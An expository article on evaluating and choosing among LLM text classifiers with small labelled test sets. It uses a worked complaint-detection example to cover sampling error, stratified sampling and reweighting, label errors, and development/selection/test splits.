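# Does the best model on a small labelled test set stay best on new data?

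## What it means to say one model is best

A large language model can sort texts into categories from written instructions alone, so a person with a classification task can choose among many ready-made models instead of training one. The usual way to choose is to run several models on a *labelled test set*, a collection of items for which people have written down the correct answers, and keep the model that gets the most right. Because someone has to read every item, the set often holds only a few dozen to a few hundred. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post is offensive. In one case, the check against human labels covered 50 posts out of 68,000.

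The researchers need answers for the 67,950 posts outside the 50-post test set. When they choose the top scorer, they infer how the models would rank on unlabelled items from how they ranked on n labelled ones. People seldom treat this choice as an inference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top result in bold and do not necessarily test whether chance could explain the lead.

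### A running example

Suppose a company wants to find complaints among its customer messages. Staff label 200 messages by hand, 40 as complaints and 160 as other, and then run models A and B on all of them.

| | Complaints (40) | Other texts (160) | All texts (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 24 (60%) | 144 (90%) | 168 (84%) |
| Model B right | 30 (75%) | 132 (82.5%) | 162 (81%) |
| Both right | 23 | 129 | 152 |
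| Only A right | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Only B right | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Neither right | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The company also scores four other models, C to F, and none of them beats A. It has five prompts for each of the six models, which makes 30 combinations. The table shows A and B with one prompt each.

The company picks A under the usual rule, because A leads by six texts, or three percentage points. The two models are both right or both wrong on 174 of the 200 texts, so only the other 26 affect the choice. A is right on 16 of those, and the other model is right on 10.

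"Best" always means best by some measure. B finds 30 of the 40 complaints and A only 24, so a company that mainly fears missing complaints could reasonably call B the better model on the same answers. Accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, is a crude measure when one class is rare. A rule that labels every text "other" would score 80%, one point below B. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, note that researchers typically use accuracy only for balanced data for this reason. The example uses accuracy anyway because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

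### True scores, rankings and populations

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if model $j$ gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The observed score is the average over the $n$ test items, $\hat\mu_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_{ij}$. The *true score*, $\mu_j = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ij}]$, which is never observed, is the score the model would get on the whole population from which the test items came. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which makes the observed score an estimate of the true one. For items scored right or wrong, the standard error of that estimate (roughly, the typical size of its error) is $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/n}$. For A's 84% on 200 texts, the standard error is 2.6 points, nearly as much as A's lead over B. The error in the difference between two models on the same items needs its own calculation.

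A *ranking* lists models in order of score. The observed ranking sorts them by observed score, and the true ranking sorts them by true score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define both in *SOTA or Luck?* and point out that although each model's observed score is right on average, once the scores are sorted, the top one tends to be too high because it got there partly by luck (the winner's curse).

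*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, with an expected value of 0 for two unrelated rankings. Six models form 15 pairs. If the observed and the true ranking differ only in that A and B swap the top two places, tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. It is also 0.87 if the swap happens between fifth and sixth place, which would not trouble the company at all. So a high tau is quite compatible with having picked the wrong model, and someone who will deploy a single model should ask about the top place separately. (Ties need an adjusted version of the formula, and on 200 items, where scores move in steps of half a point,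 ties are not rare.)

The *target population* is all the items on which the company will use the chosen model, now and later. It may differ from the population on which the true score is defined. If staff took their 200 texts from emails that arrived in March, the true score is the model's score on emails like those, but the target population may include chat messages in December about a product that did not exist in March.

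*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compares ten widely reused public test sets, or benchmarks, with the populations behind them. Seven of the benchmarks excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units in their population. One of the ten tests whether a model can predict missing links in a network of word meanings. When Li trained models on the full network and scored them with the excluded candidate answers put back, only one of 15 pairs of models changed order. That reversal disappeared once Li reweighted the restored candidates to resemble the original ones in how many links they had. The choice of metric mattered more, since two standard metrics put 6 of the 15 pairs in opposite orders on the benchmark's own candidates. These were specialised graph models, so the frequencies are weak evidence about language models, but the order of any set of models depends on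 the population and the metric.

### Configurations

"Model A" in the table is shorthand for a *configuration*, meaning a model together with its prompt, any worked examples in the prompt, its decoding settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is) and any program around it. The 84% is the score of that whole configuration. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, makes the same point about agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop. A leaderboard row describes the whole configuration, and a claim about the model alone would require testing several models in each of several setups.

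A model replies in free text, so somebody has to turn a reply such as "this looks like a complaint" into a label. This step is easy to overlook. Desai and colleagues examined 27 papers, and only 4 described it. One team asked the model repeatedly until it produced a number, and another discarded the texts that set off a content filter. Discarding texts can affect a ranking directly, because two models that refuse different texts are no longer scored on the same items.

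### Four claims of growing strength

With these terms in place, "A is the best model" can mean at least four things:

1. A is best on these 200 items.
2. A is best on new items from the same source.
3. A is best on items from a different source.
4. A is best however one prompts it.

Showing that model A is best on these items takes little more than counting correct answers, but the count depends on who supplied the labels. In one set of agent tasks that Huang reanalysed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first with expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first with labels from an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. The ranking can also change between runs, because a model that samples its words may answer the same text differently each time. In an example from Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two thirds of the variance of the score then comes from randomness in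 the answers, and one third from the draw of questions. Real classification tasks are probably less noisy, since models answer many texts the same way every time.

The score estimates a different quantity when the question is about new items from the same source. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the set, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed questions but not for the wider universe. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions that are together sufficient for generalizing to new items: the test data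 are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough items. The company's test would fail the first condition if its texts had been in a model's training data, and the second if staff had labelled only the texts they found easy to judge.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared models on small subsets of large benchmarks, then checked the results on fresh items that had not been used to choose the subsets. Moving to fresh items made the comparisons only slightly less reliable. The main limit was that a small subset could dependably order two models only when their performance differed by a lot.

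A larger test set from the old source does not help when the new items come from a different source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call applying results to a new source extrapolation, as opposed to generalization, and it requires evidence that performance is stable across sources. They also argue that models can keep their ranking even when their scores change. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet image-recognition test from scratch, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. In the running example, the ranking could change. Suppose a second inbox holds equal numbers of complaints and other texts, and both models keep the accuracy they had on each class. A would then score 75% and B 78.75%. We can calculate these scores only because the 200 texts include both classes. If the second inbox also held messages in Spanish and the test set had none, reweighting the existing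 results could not show which model handles them better. Huang states this limit as a requirement of common support.

The claim that A is best however one prompts it covers a wider range of configurations, whereas the other claims covered a wider range of items. Read strictly, it means that A with its worst prompt beats B with its best, which will seldom be true of two close models. A more useful reading is that A stays ahead over a stated range of reasonable prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran 45 configurations on 50 texts that nine people had also judged. Agreement with the human majority averaged 76.3% and ranged from 66% to 84%. Some of that spread comes from the three different models among the configurations, so it overstates the effect of rewording alone. In a separate test on safety labels,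 Messing attributes only about 4% of the variance to prompt wording. Whatever its size, this error does not shrink as the test set grows, because more texts under one prompt provide evidence about only that prompt.

These claims can be wrong in four ways. Sampling error is the gap between a model's observed score and its true score that comes from which items were drawn for the test set. Selection misleads because the highest of several scores tends to reflect good luck as well as ability. Distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the data the model is used on. Configuration choice misleads when the models rank differently under the prompts tested than under other reasonable prompts. Adding more items from the same source reduces sampling error and the luck in the winning score, but it doesn't reduce distribution shift or the effect of prompt choice.

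### Prompted and fine-tuned models

A prompted model learns nothing from the labelled items it is tested on. Its parameters, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same whether it reads one text or all 200, and with the randomness switched off it should give each text the same label whatever else is in the set. If someone pastes labelled items into the prompt as examples, the parameters still do not change, but the model does use those items, so they cannot double as test items. Even without such examples, a prompted model may still overfit a test set.

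The person who chooses the prompt does learn from the labelled set, though. That person runs a prompt, reads the mistakes, rewords the instructions and runs it again, or tries five prompts and keeps the best. Fang and colleagues point out that even if several prompts had identical true scores, their observed scores on a finite set would differ a little, and keeping the highest would favour whichever prompt suited those particular texts. This can happen without any training. Desai and colleagues found that researchers refined prompts by informal trial and error against trusted labels in eight of the 27 social science papers, and used an automated search in one more.

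An older result suggests how much information can enter this way. Researchers had credited language models with learning new tasks from a handful of examples, but had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompts. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) used only the handful to choose prompts. Those prompts were barely better than random picks and far worse than prompts chosen on the larger held-out sets, so some of the performance credited to the models had clearly come from the extra labels. The models of that time are long obsolete, and the size of the effect may well be different now.

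Fine-tuning is different because it continues a model's training on labelled examples and changes its parameters. A fine-tuned model may have memorised the items it trained on, so its score on them is not evidence of how well it will do on new ones. A different sample of training items would also have produced a somewhat different model. "The fine-tuned model is best" can therefore refer to one finished model or to the training procedure that produced it, and a claim about the procedure has to account for chance in the choice of training items as well as test items.

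Whether a fine-tuned model belongs among the candidates depends partly on how many labelled examples there are. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding by Pecher and colleagues that fine-tuned models need about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but can need thousands on two-class tasks to beat a prompt that contains no examples. It also cites a study with 189 training examples in which a simple trained classifier beat every language model prompted without examples. Training seems to have an advantage when there are many classes. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), fine-tuning stayed ahead of an untrained decision model on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. The company has two classes and 200 labelled texts, so the evidence could point either way, and it can't use the same texts both to train a model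 and to test whether the training helped.

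## Choosing which items to label, and what stratification does

The company receives far more messages than its staff can read, so someone has to decide which 200 to label. The most basic method is simple random sampling, which gives every message the same chance of being chosen. The number of complaints in the set then varies by chance. If 20% of all messages are complaints, a random 200 will contain 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so a set with 34 or 46 would not be unusual.

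Stratified sampling removes that luck by dividing the messages into groups, called *strata*, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the test set matches its share of the target population, which here means 40 complaints and 160 other texts. (A stratified split applies the same rule when dividing items that already have labels.) The company could instead oversample the rare stratum and label, say, 100 complaints and 100 other texts.

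Stratifying by class is difficult because nobody knows which messages are complaints until someone reads them. The company could stratify on something it knows beforehand, such as the label a cheap model predicts, but it would gain somewhat less than the figures below suggest. Or it could draw messages at random and reweight the results afterwards to match the true class shares. With 200 texts, this is nearly as precise as stratifying, provided the company knows the true share of complaints from another source.

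### Where the gain comes from

An item's result can differ from the model's true score because its whole stratum is easier or harder than average, or because it comes out differently from other items in the same stratum. For an item $i$ in stratum $h$, $Y_i - \mu = (Y_i - \mu_h) + (\mu_h - \mu)$, where $\mu_h$ is the model's true score within the stratum. Squaring this and averaging over the population gives

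$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\sum_h W_h \sigma_h^2}_{\text{within strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h(\mu_h - \mu)^2}_{\text{between strata}},$$

where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the population and $\sigma_h^2 = \mu_h(1-\mu_h)$ is the variance inside it. The cross term vanishes because deviations within a stratum average to zero.

A simple random sample of $n$ items gives a score with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ includes both the variance within strata and the variance between them. Proportional allocation fixes the mix of strata, which removes the between-strata part and leaves a variance of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2$, where $W_h$ is the share of the population in stratum $h$ and $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance within that stratum.

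If the accuracies in the running example are the true ones, model A is right on 60% of complaints and 90% of other texts. Its total variance per text is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344. The variance within the two groups accounts for 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.1200 of this, and the variance between them accounts for the remaining 0.0144. Proportional stratification removes the between-group part, which lowers the standard error of A's score from 2.59 to 2.45 points. Labelling 24 more random texts would give the same gain.

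The gain from stratification is small because it fixes only the number of complaints in the test set, and most of the error comes from which complaints and which other texts are drawn. Each extra complaint that replaces a non-complaint lowers A's expected score by 0.15 points, so a standard deviation of 5.7 complaints produces an error of about 0.85 points. For B, the gain is practically nil because its accuracy is similar in the two classes (75% and 82.5%).

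The company cares more about the difference between the models. Each text scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is 0.1291, of which 0.0081, or about 6%, lies between the classes. Stratifying by class removes that part, which lowers the standard error of A's lead from 2.54 to 2.46 points, the same improvement as labelling 13 more random texts. Stratifying therefore makes a score slightly more precise, but it doesn't replace labelling more items.

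### A balanced test set can put the wrong model first

Oversampling can badly distort the score if people forget to correct for it. Suppose the test set holds 100 complaints and 100 other texts from the same inbox. The unweighted averages are then 75% for A and 78.75% for B, the same as for the evenly split second inbox described earlier, but here the inbox hasn't changed. Complaints, on which B is better, make up half the test set but only a fifth of the inbox.

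*Reweighting* repairs this. It averages the scores of the strata with the shares they have in the target population:

$$\hat\mu_{w} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat\mu_h.$$

This gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84% for A and 81% for B, so A leads again. Each complaint then counts as 0.4 of a text, and every other text as 1.6.

Reweighting can make the score less precise. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, derive the variance of the reweighted score for any allocation as $\sum_h W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h$, where $n_h$ is the number of labelled items in the stratum. A balanced set puts half its labels on a fifth of the population, which leaves the other four fifths thinly covered. In the example, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

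| Design (200 texts) | A's score | B's score | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.59 | 2.77 | 2.54 |
| Proportional | 2.45 | 2.77 | 2.46 |
| Half complaints, reweighted | 2.59 | 3.16 | 2.75 |

For comparing A and B, 200 balanced texts are worth about 160 proportional ones.

Fang and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to aim for balance across labels, so that a few common categories do not dominate the evaluation, and to stratify by any subgroup they plan to analyse, such as time period or data source. This is good advice for measuring how a model does on each class. With 100 complaints instead of 40, the standard error of A's accuracy on complaints falls from 7.7 to 4.9 points. And if only 1% of messages were complaints, a random sample of 200 would contain none about 13% of the time. But the unweighted accuracy on the balanced set is the average of the two class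 accuracies, so it can mislead if used as an estimate of accuracy on the inbox. A team that values both classes equally may well prefer this average, but it should state that this is the figure it is reporting.

Balancing the set changes other measures too. In the original 20/80 set, 60% of the texts that A flags as complaints are complaints. In a balanced set, the figure would be 86%, only because there are fewer non-complaints for A to flag by mistake.

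Reweighting also requires the true class shares and a random sample within each class, and a balanced set cannot supply either. The shares matter because A and B would tie if a third of the messages were complaints. If staff find their 100 complaints by searching for "refund" or "angry", they will get the ones that are easy to find, and reweighting the classes will not correct that. If they instead read random messages until they have 100 complaints, they will read about 500 and have in effect labelled all of them. Discarding 300 to balance the classes would be a waste, since using all 500 would bring the standard error of A's lead down to 1.6 points.

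### What to stratify on

According to the formula, stratification removes more variance the more the model's accuracy differs between strata. Kumar and Raj describe the extreme case, in which every stratum is "pure", meaning the model is always right or always wrong within it, so one label per stratum would be enough.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, try to get closer to that by stratifying on predicted performance. They first estimate the chance that the model will classify each unlabelled image correctly, using the model's own confidence or that of a stronger model. A clustering algorithm then groups images with similar chances into ten strata, and annotators label a random sample from each. They tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images from written class names. On CIFAR-10,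 a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels for the same precision. On a set of car photographs it needed about a fifth as many, and on a third set it needed just as many. Predicted performance generally produced better strata than the images' visual features.

There is little reason to expect a tenfold gain on customer messages. Even if A's confidence split the texts into one half where A is right 99% of the time and another where it is right 69% of the time, stratifying on that confidence would remove only 17% of the variance. A tenfold gain would require a signal that identified nearly all of A's mistakes in advance. The vision results are also for estimating a single model's accuracy, and strata that work well for that may reduce the variance much less when estimating the difference between two models.

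Test items can be stratified by both difficulty and class. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Garai and Samui, 2026) searched for small audio models that recognise spoken keywords or bird calls. It used a larger "teacher" model's uncertainty to sort recordings into three levels of difficulty, then divided each level by class. This cut the variance of the scores by 41% compared with random evaluation. But with a teacher that had selective weaknesses, Kendall's tau between the approximate ranking and the full one dropped to 0.41, from 0.74 on the keyword task with the proper teacher. The teacher also helped to train the candidates, so poor strata may not explain the whole drop.

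Another option is to give more labels to strata where results vary more. Neyman allocation, the optimal rule, sets $n_h$ in proportion to $W_h\sigma_h$. In the running example, the optimal number of complaints is 58 for estimating A's score, 44 for B's, and 49 for the difference, so no single allocation is best for every candidate. For the difference, the optimal allocation improves on the proportional one by less than 0.02 points. Neyman allocation also requires knowing the variances beforehand. Kumar and Raj propose estimating them from a pilot round of labels, but a small pilot estimates them badly and a large one uses up the labelling budget. Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation based on poor predictions could do worse than simple random sampling, whereas proportional allocation consistently did at least as well as simple random sampling. For a few hundred items, proportional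 allocation seems the sensible default.

Small strata are harmless when they are used only to steady the overall score, but a separate score for each one can be very unreliable. If 2% of the messages are in Spanish, a proportional test set contains four of them. A model that gets all four right could have a true accuracy on Spanish anywhere from about 40% to 100%, yet the usual formula would give a standard error of zero. If the model's accuracy on Spanish is 80%, the company would need about 64 Spanish messages to score it with a standard error of five points. It can oversample Spanish messages and reweight them in the overall score, or merge them with another group and make no claim about Spanish.

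For comparing two particular models, the most useful stratum is the messages on which their answers differ, which can be found without labels. A text on which A and B agree adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy, whatever its true label. A and B disagree on 13% of texts, so the company could run both on about 1,540 unlabelled messages, have staff label only the 200 or so on which they disagree, and multiply the average difference on those by 0.13. If A were again right on 16 out of every 26, the standard error of its lead would be about 0.9 points, compared with 2.54 for 200 random texts. The company could not use such a set to measure either model's accuracy, and the set would be of limited use for the other four candidates. Its labels also need more care than usual, because texts on which the models disagree are probably harder for people too.

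Building a test set from items that models *fail* makes this risk much greater. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined classifiers' errors on 50,000 ImageNet images that people had since relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one standard classifier missed, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers missed. A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its label is wrong, so selecting failures gathers both kinds. Texts with two possible labels may behave differently from images with a thousand, but anyone who adds "hard cases" to a test set should have people check those labels first.

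### More items or more annotators per item

People make labelling mistakes, and a common remedy is to have three people label each item and use the majority label. For the same money, the company could have one person label three times as many items.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, to pick the better of two binary classifiers with a large enough labelling budget, it is best to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times. They assume that each annotator is right with probability $q$ above one half, and that errors do not favour the worse classifier. They conjecture that the same holds for smaller budgets, and found no exception in a numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings.

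Label errors shrink the expected gap between two models from $\varepsilon$ to $(2q-1)\varepsilon$. Using the majority label of three annotators makes this reduced gap at most 1.5 times as large as it is with one annotator. Labelling three times as many items, with one label each, is always better because it reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, about 1.73.

Suppose A really is three points better, the company can pay for 600 labels, and each annotator is right 90% of the time. With one label on each of 600 texts, A's expected lead shrinks to 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, and A comes out ahead about 95% of the time. With three labels on each of 200 texts, the expected lead is 2.8 points, with a standard error of 2.5, and A comes out ahead about 87% of the time.

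The result applies to the order of the models, not their scores. With single labels that are 90% accurate, A would appear to be right 77% of the time instead of 84%. The result also assumes that finding another unlabelled item takes almost no money or effort, which is true of an inbox but not of rare medical cases. Dorner and Hardt leave tasks with more than two classes as an open problem. They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small first batch, to find out where the instructions are unclear. If most annotators misread an instruction in the same way, the majority label will be wrong too.

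The assumption that errors do not favour the worse model deserves the most attention now that people use language models to help with labelling. Fang and colleagues describe a workflow in which a strong model, ideally not one of those being compared, proposes the gold labels and people verify them. If A drafts the labels and tired staff accept some of its mistakes, each one counts in A's favour, and labelling more texts the same way will not remove this bias.

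### When wrong labels change the order

Random label errors make the difference between two models harder to see. If one model makes the same errors as the labels, the worse model can score higher, though the evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked five crowd workers to check each one. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. Correcting them left the rankings on two image benchmarks essentially unchanged. But on the mislabelled ImageNet images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. The model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels came 29th by the corrected ones, and the last came first. If the share of such images rose from about 3% to 9%, a small model would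 overtake a larger one from the same family. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned the labelling habits behind the errors. A model fine-tuned on the company's labels could learn its staff's habits in the same way, but a prompted model could not, because it has not trained on those labels.

In a more recent and apparently worse case, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, drew 100 random items from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. They found that 48 items needed correction, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample. The original leader fell to seventh place, and a system that had been seventh rose to a tie for first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings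 (like tau, it is 1 for identical orders) was only 0.32. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full uncorrected set of 1,534, so wrong labels changed the order more than drawing a small sample did.

Their examples include five items where annotators had forgotten to tell the database to count each distinct entry only once. The system that rose to first place had done this correctly and was marked wrong, while a weaker system made the annotators' mistake on two of these items and was marked right. But the corrections also reworded 19 of the questions, so part of the reshuffle comes from a slightly different test.

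Guo's results point the other way. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from failures, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but tau between the old and new rankings of 103 models was 0.90. On a subset with human corrections it was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. High error rates do not by themselves scramble a ranking. What matters is whether the errors hit the models unequally, and how close the models were to begin with. (Small test sets are no safer from errors as such: *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports mistakes in about 42% of items in two logic test sets of 275 and 100 items, and accuracy gains of 11 to 23 points after correction.)

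A and B are close, and correcting the label of any of the 26 texts on which they disagree moves a point from one model to the other. If four of the 16 texts that only A got right had wrong labels, with no errors in the other direction, B would be ahead by 14 to 12. Those four errors would be 2% of the test set, a lower rate than the average Northcutt and colleagues found. So the company should have someone relabel all 26 texts without seeing the models' answers or the original labels. Rechecking only the texts that A got wrong would be a mistake, because it could raise A's score but never lower it.

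## Dividing the labelled items between development, selection and final testing

Staff want to use the company's 200 labelled texts to find the models' mistakes and improve the prompts, then to choose one of the 30 configurations, and then to tell their manager how accurate it will be. If they use all 200 for all three tasks, the accuracy they report will probably be too high, because they will have fitted the prompts to those texts.

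In automatic prompt tuning, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt, and the version that scores best on a few labelled items is kept. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tuned a research agent's prompts this way and scored its cited reports from 0 to 1. The best of seven versions gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but only 0.079 on 500 new tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing between prompts with few tasks and a noisy judge, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key copied from the training questions, but the key earned no extra reward even on those questions.

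Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found an average gain of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones, across 17 tuning runs. The gap could be much larger in a single run. On a legal task, one model gained 20 points on 25 tuning items and 2 points on 49 new ones. Accuracy was 95.3% when the tuner had access to the test items and 73.4% when it did not.

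A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new items.

Inflated scores do not necessarily change the order of the models. If staff tune every model's prompt equally hard on the same texts, all the scores may rise by similar amounts. But if they spend a day on A's prompt and give B a standard one, A's three-point lead could easily come from the tuning. Comparing the models on fresh texts removes any advantage specific to the tuning texts, though A will still have the more carefully written prompt.

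### Explore, Select, Evaluate

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled items into three parts, for development, selection and final testing. The table shows one possible set of sizes for the 200 texts, based on their shares.

| Part | Recommended share | Texts | Complaints | What staff do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 10–20% | 40 | 8 | Read mistakes and rewrite prompts freely |
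| Select | 40–60% | 100 | 20 | Score a fixed list of configurations and pick the best |
| Evaluate | 20–30% | 60 | 12 | Score the chosen configuration |

Overfitting in the Explore part is expected and harmless, because nobody reports a score from it. Staff freeze the list of prompts before moving to the Select part and make no changes after seeing the results. The score on the Evaluate part is then an unbiased estimate of performance on new texts from the same source, because the Evaluate texts did not influence the choice of configuration.

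With 200 texts, each part is uncomfortably small. In the Explore part, A would make about six mistakes, which are few to learn from when improving a prompt. In the Select part, the standard error of A's lead over B would be 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 on all 200 texts. If A really is three points better, it would come out ahead about 80% of the time instead of 88%. In the Evaluate part, an observed accuracy of 84% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 91%, and 12 complaints are too few to give a good estimate of how many complaints the model misses.

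The company therefore gets an unbiased accuracy figure but chooses less reliably between the models. If nobody will rely on that figure, it can merge the last two parts and select on 160 texts, which raises the chance of ranking A above B to about 85%. If labelling is cheap, a better solution is to use all 200 texts for exploring and selecting, and label a fresh random batch for evaluation once the choice is final. This also helps when the same people label texts and write prompts, because someone who has labelled all 200 texts has already seen the Evaluate part.

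The final test items remain a fair test only as long as their result does not affect the choice of model. Suppose the winner scores only 76% on the 60 texts, and staff switch to the runner-up because it does better on them. The texts are then selection data, and the runner-up's score on them is probably too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tuned prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes, describes a stricter routine. The researchers measured the existing prompt on held-out consultations before the search began, ran the winning candidate on them once, and adopted it only if it beat the existing prompt there. One candidate gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used for selection, with 8 wins and 3 losses, but showed no improvement on the 47 held-out ones, so they kept the existing prompt.

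### Cross-validation and repeated splits

Cross-validation is the usual way to avoid giving up so many labels. In five-fold cross-validation, the company would divide its texts into five parts of 40, train a model on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part had been the test set once. Every text is then used for both training and testing, but no model is tested on texts it was trained on.

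Cross-validation adds nothing when the prompt is fixed. Fang and colleagues point out that, with randomness switched off, the model gives each text the same label in every fold. Because A gets 168 of the 200 texts right, its average accuracy over five equal folds is 84% however the company divides the texts.

Repeated splitting can make a trained model's score much more precise. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measure this benefit as a "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. With a fifth of the data held out each time, the gains from 200 splits of simulated data ranged from about 5 for a simple linear method to 15 for a method that varied more with its training data. On real medical images and customer reviews, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11.

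Their approximate formula for the gain from $K$ random splits shows why fixed prompts are different:

$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of data held out, multiplied by the correlation between the errors that two separately trained models make on the same items. A fixed prompt makes the same errors every time, so the correlation is 1 and $\omega$ is 0.2. The gain can't exceed 5, which is the benefit of scoring all 200 texts instead of 40. If retraining changes the errors enough to lower the correlation to 0.3, $\omega$ is 0.06 and 20 splits give a gain of about 9, because errors specific to individual models partly cancel out.

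Since 20 splits mean training 20 times, Eve and colleagues suggest estimating $\omega$ after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. How the folds are drawn seems to matter less than their number. Stratifying by class left the precision almost unchanged for three image networks on balanced data, though Eve and colleagues still recommend it because it takes no extra work. In *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation*, Spezia and Recamonde-Mendoza (2025) tested a more elaborate method on 20 data sets, grouping similar items and spreading each group across the folds. Combined with class stratification, this method beat the alternatives on balanced data, but ordinary stratified folds did better when classes were unequal, as they are in the company's inbox.

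Repeated splitting can also change which model comes first. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa won on most single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn, which pulled its average slightly below BERT's. BERT came first in 24% of runs that used a single split and 56% of runs that averaged 20 splits. A company that trains one model, notices when training has failed and tries again might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa despite its lower average.

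Repeated splitting is useful for prompted models when something changes from split to split, such as the labelled examples in the prompt or the configuration selected. For instance, the company could pick the best of its 30 configurations on 160 texts, score it on the other 40, and repeat this five times with different splits. The average score estimates how well this selection procedure performs, and different rounds may choose different configurations. This works only if the selection is mechanical and uses none of the 40 held-out texts. If someone wrote the prompts after reading all 200 texts, the held-out texts may have already influenced the configurations in every round.

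### What each kind of split estimates

So far, the parts have been random draws from the same texts. Other ways of dividing them lead to scores that answer different questions.

| Split | How the company would make it | What the held-out score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the messages | Accuracy on more messages like these |
| Stratified by class | Shuffle complaints and other texts separately | The same, with the share of complaints fixed |
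| Grouped | Keep all messages from one customer together | Accuracy on customers not seen during development |
| By time | Hold out the latest messages | Accuracy in one later period |
| Adversarial | Make the held-out part as unlike the rest as possible | Accuracy under one artificial kind of change |

A stratified random split makes the parts resemble each other. This helps when comparing scores between parts, but the held-out part then contains the same customers, products and weeks as the rest. If next month's messages are different, the held-out scores won't show whether a model does worse on them.

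Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026) give an extreme example in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*. They trained an image model to recognise 14 types of script in 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. With a random split of pages, stratified by class, the model classified 97% of pages correctly. When they kept all the pages of each manuscript in the same part of the split, it got 54%. A scholar who wants to classify a newly found manuscript should expect accuracy of around 54%. Most of the gap remained when the images were reduced to black ink on a white background, so the model was not relying only on the look of the parchment.

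### Repeated and related items

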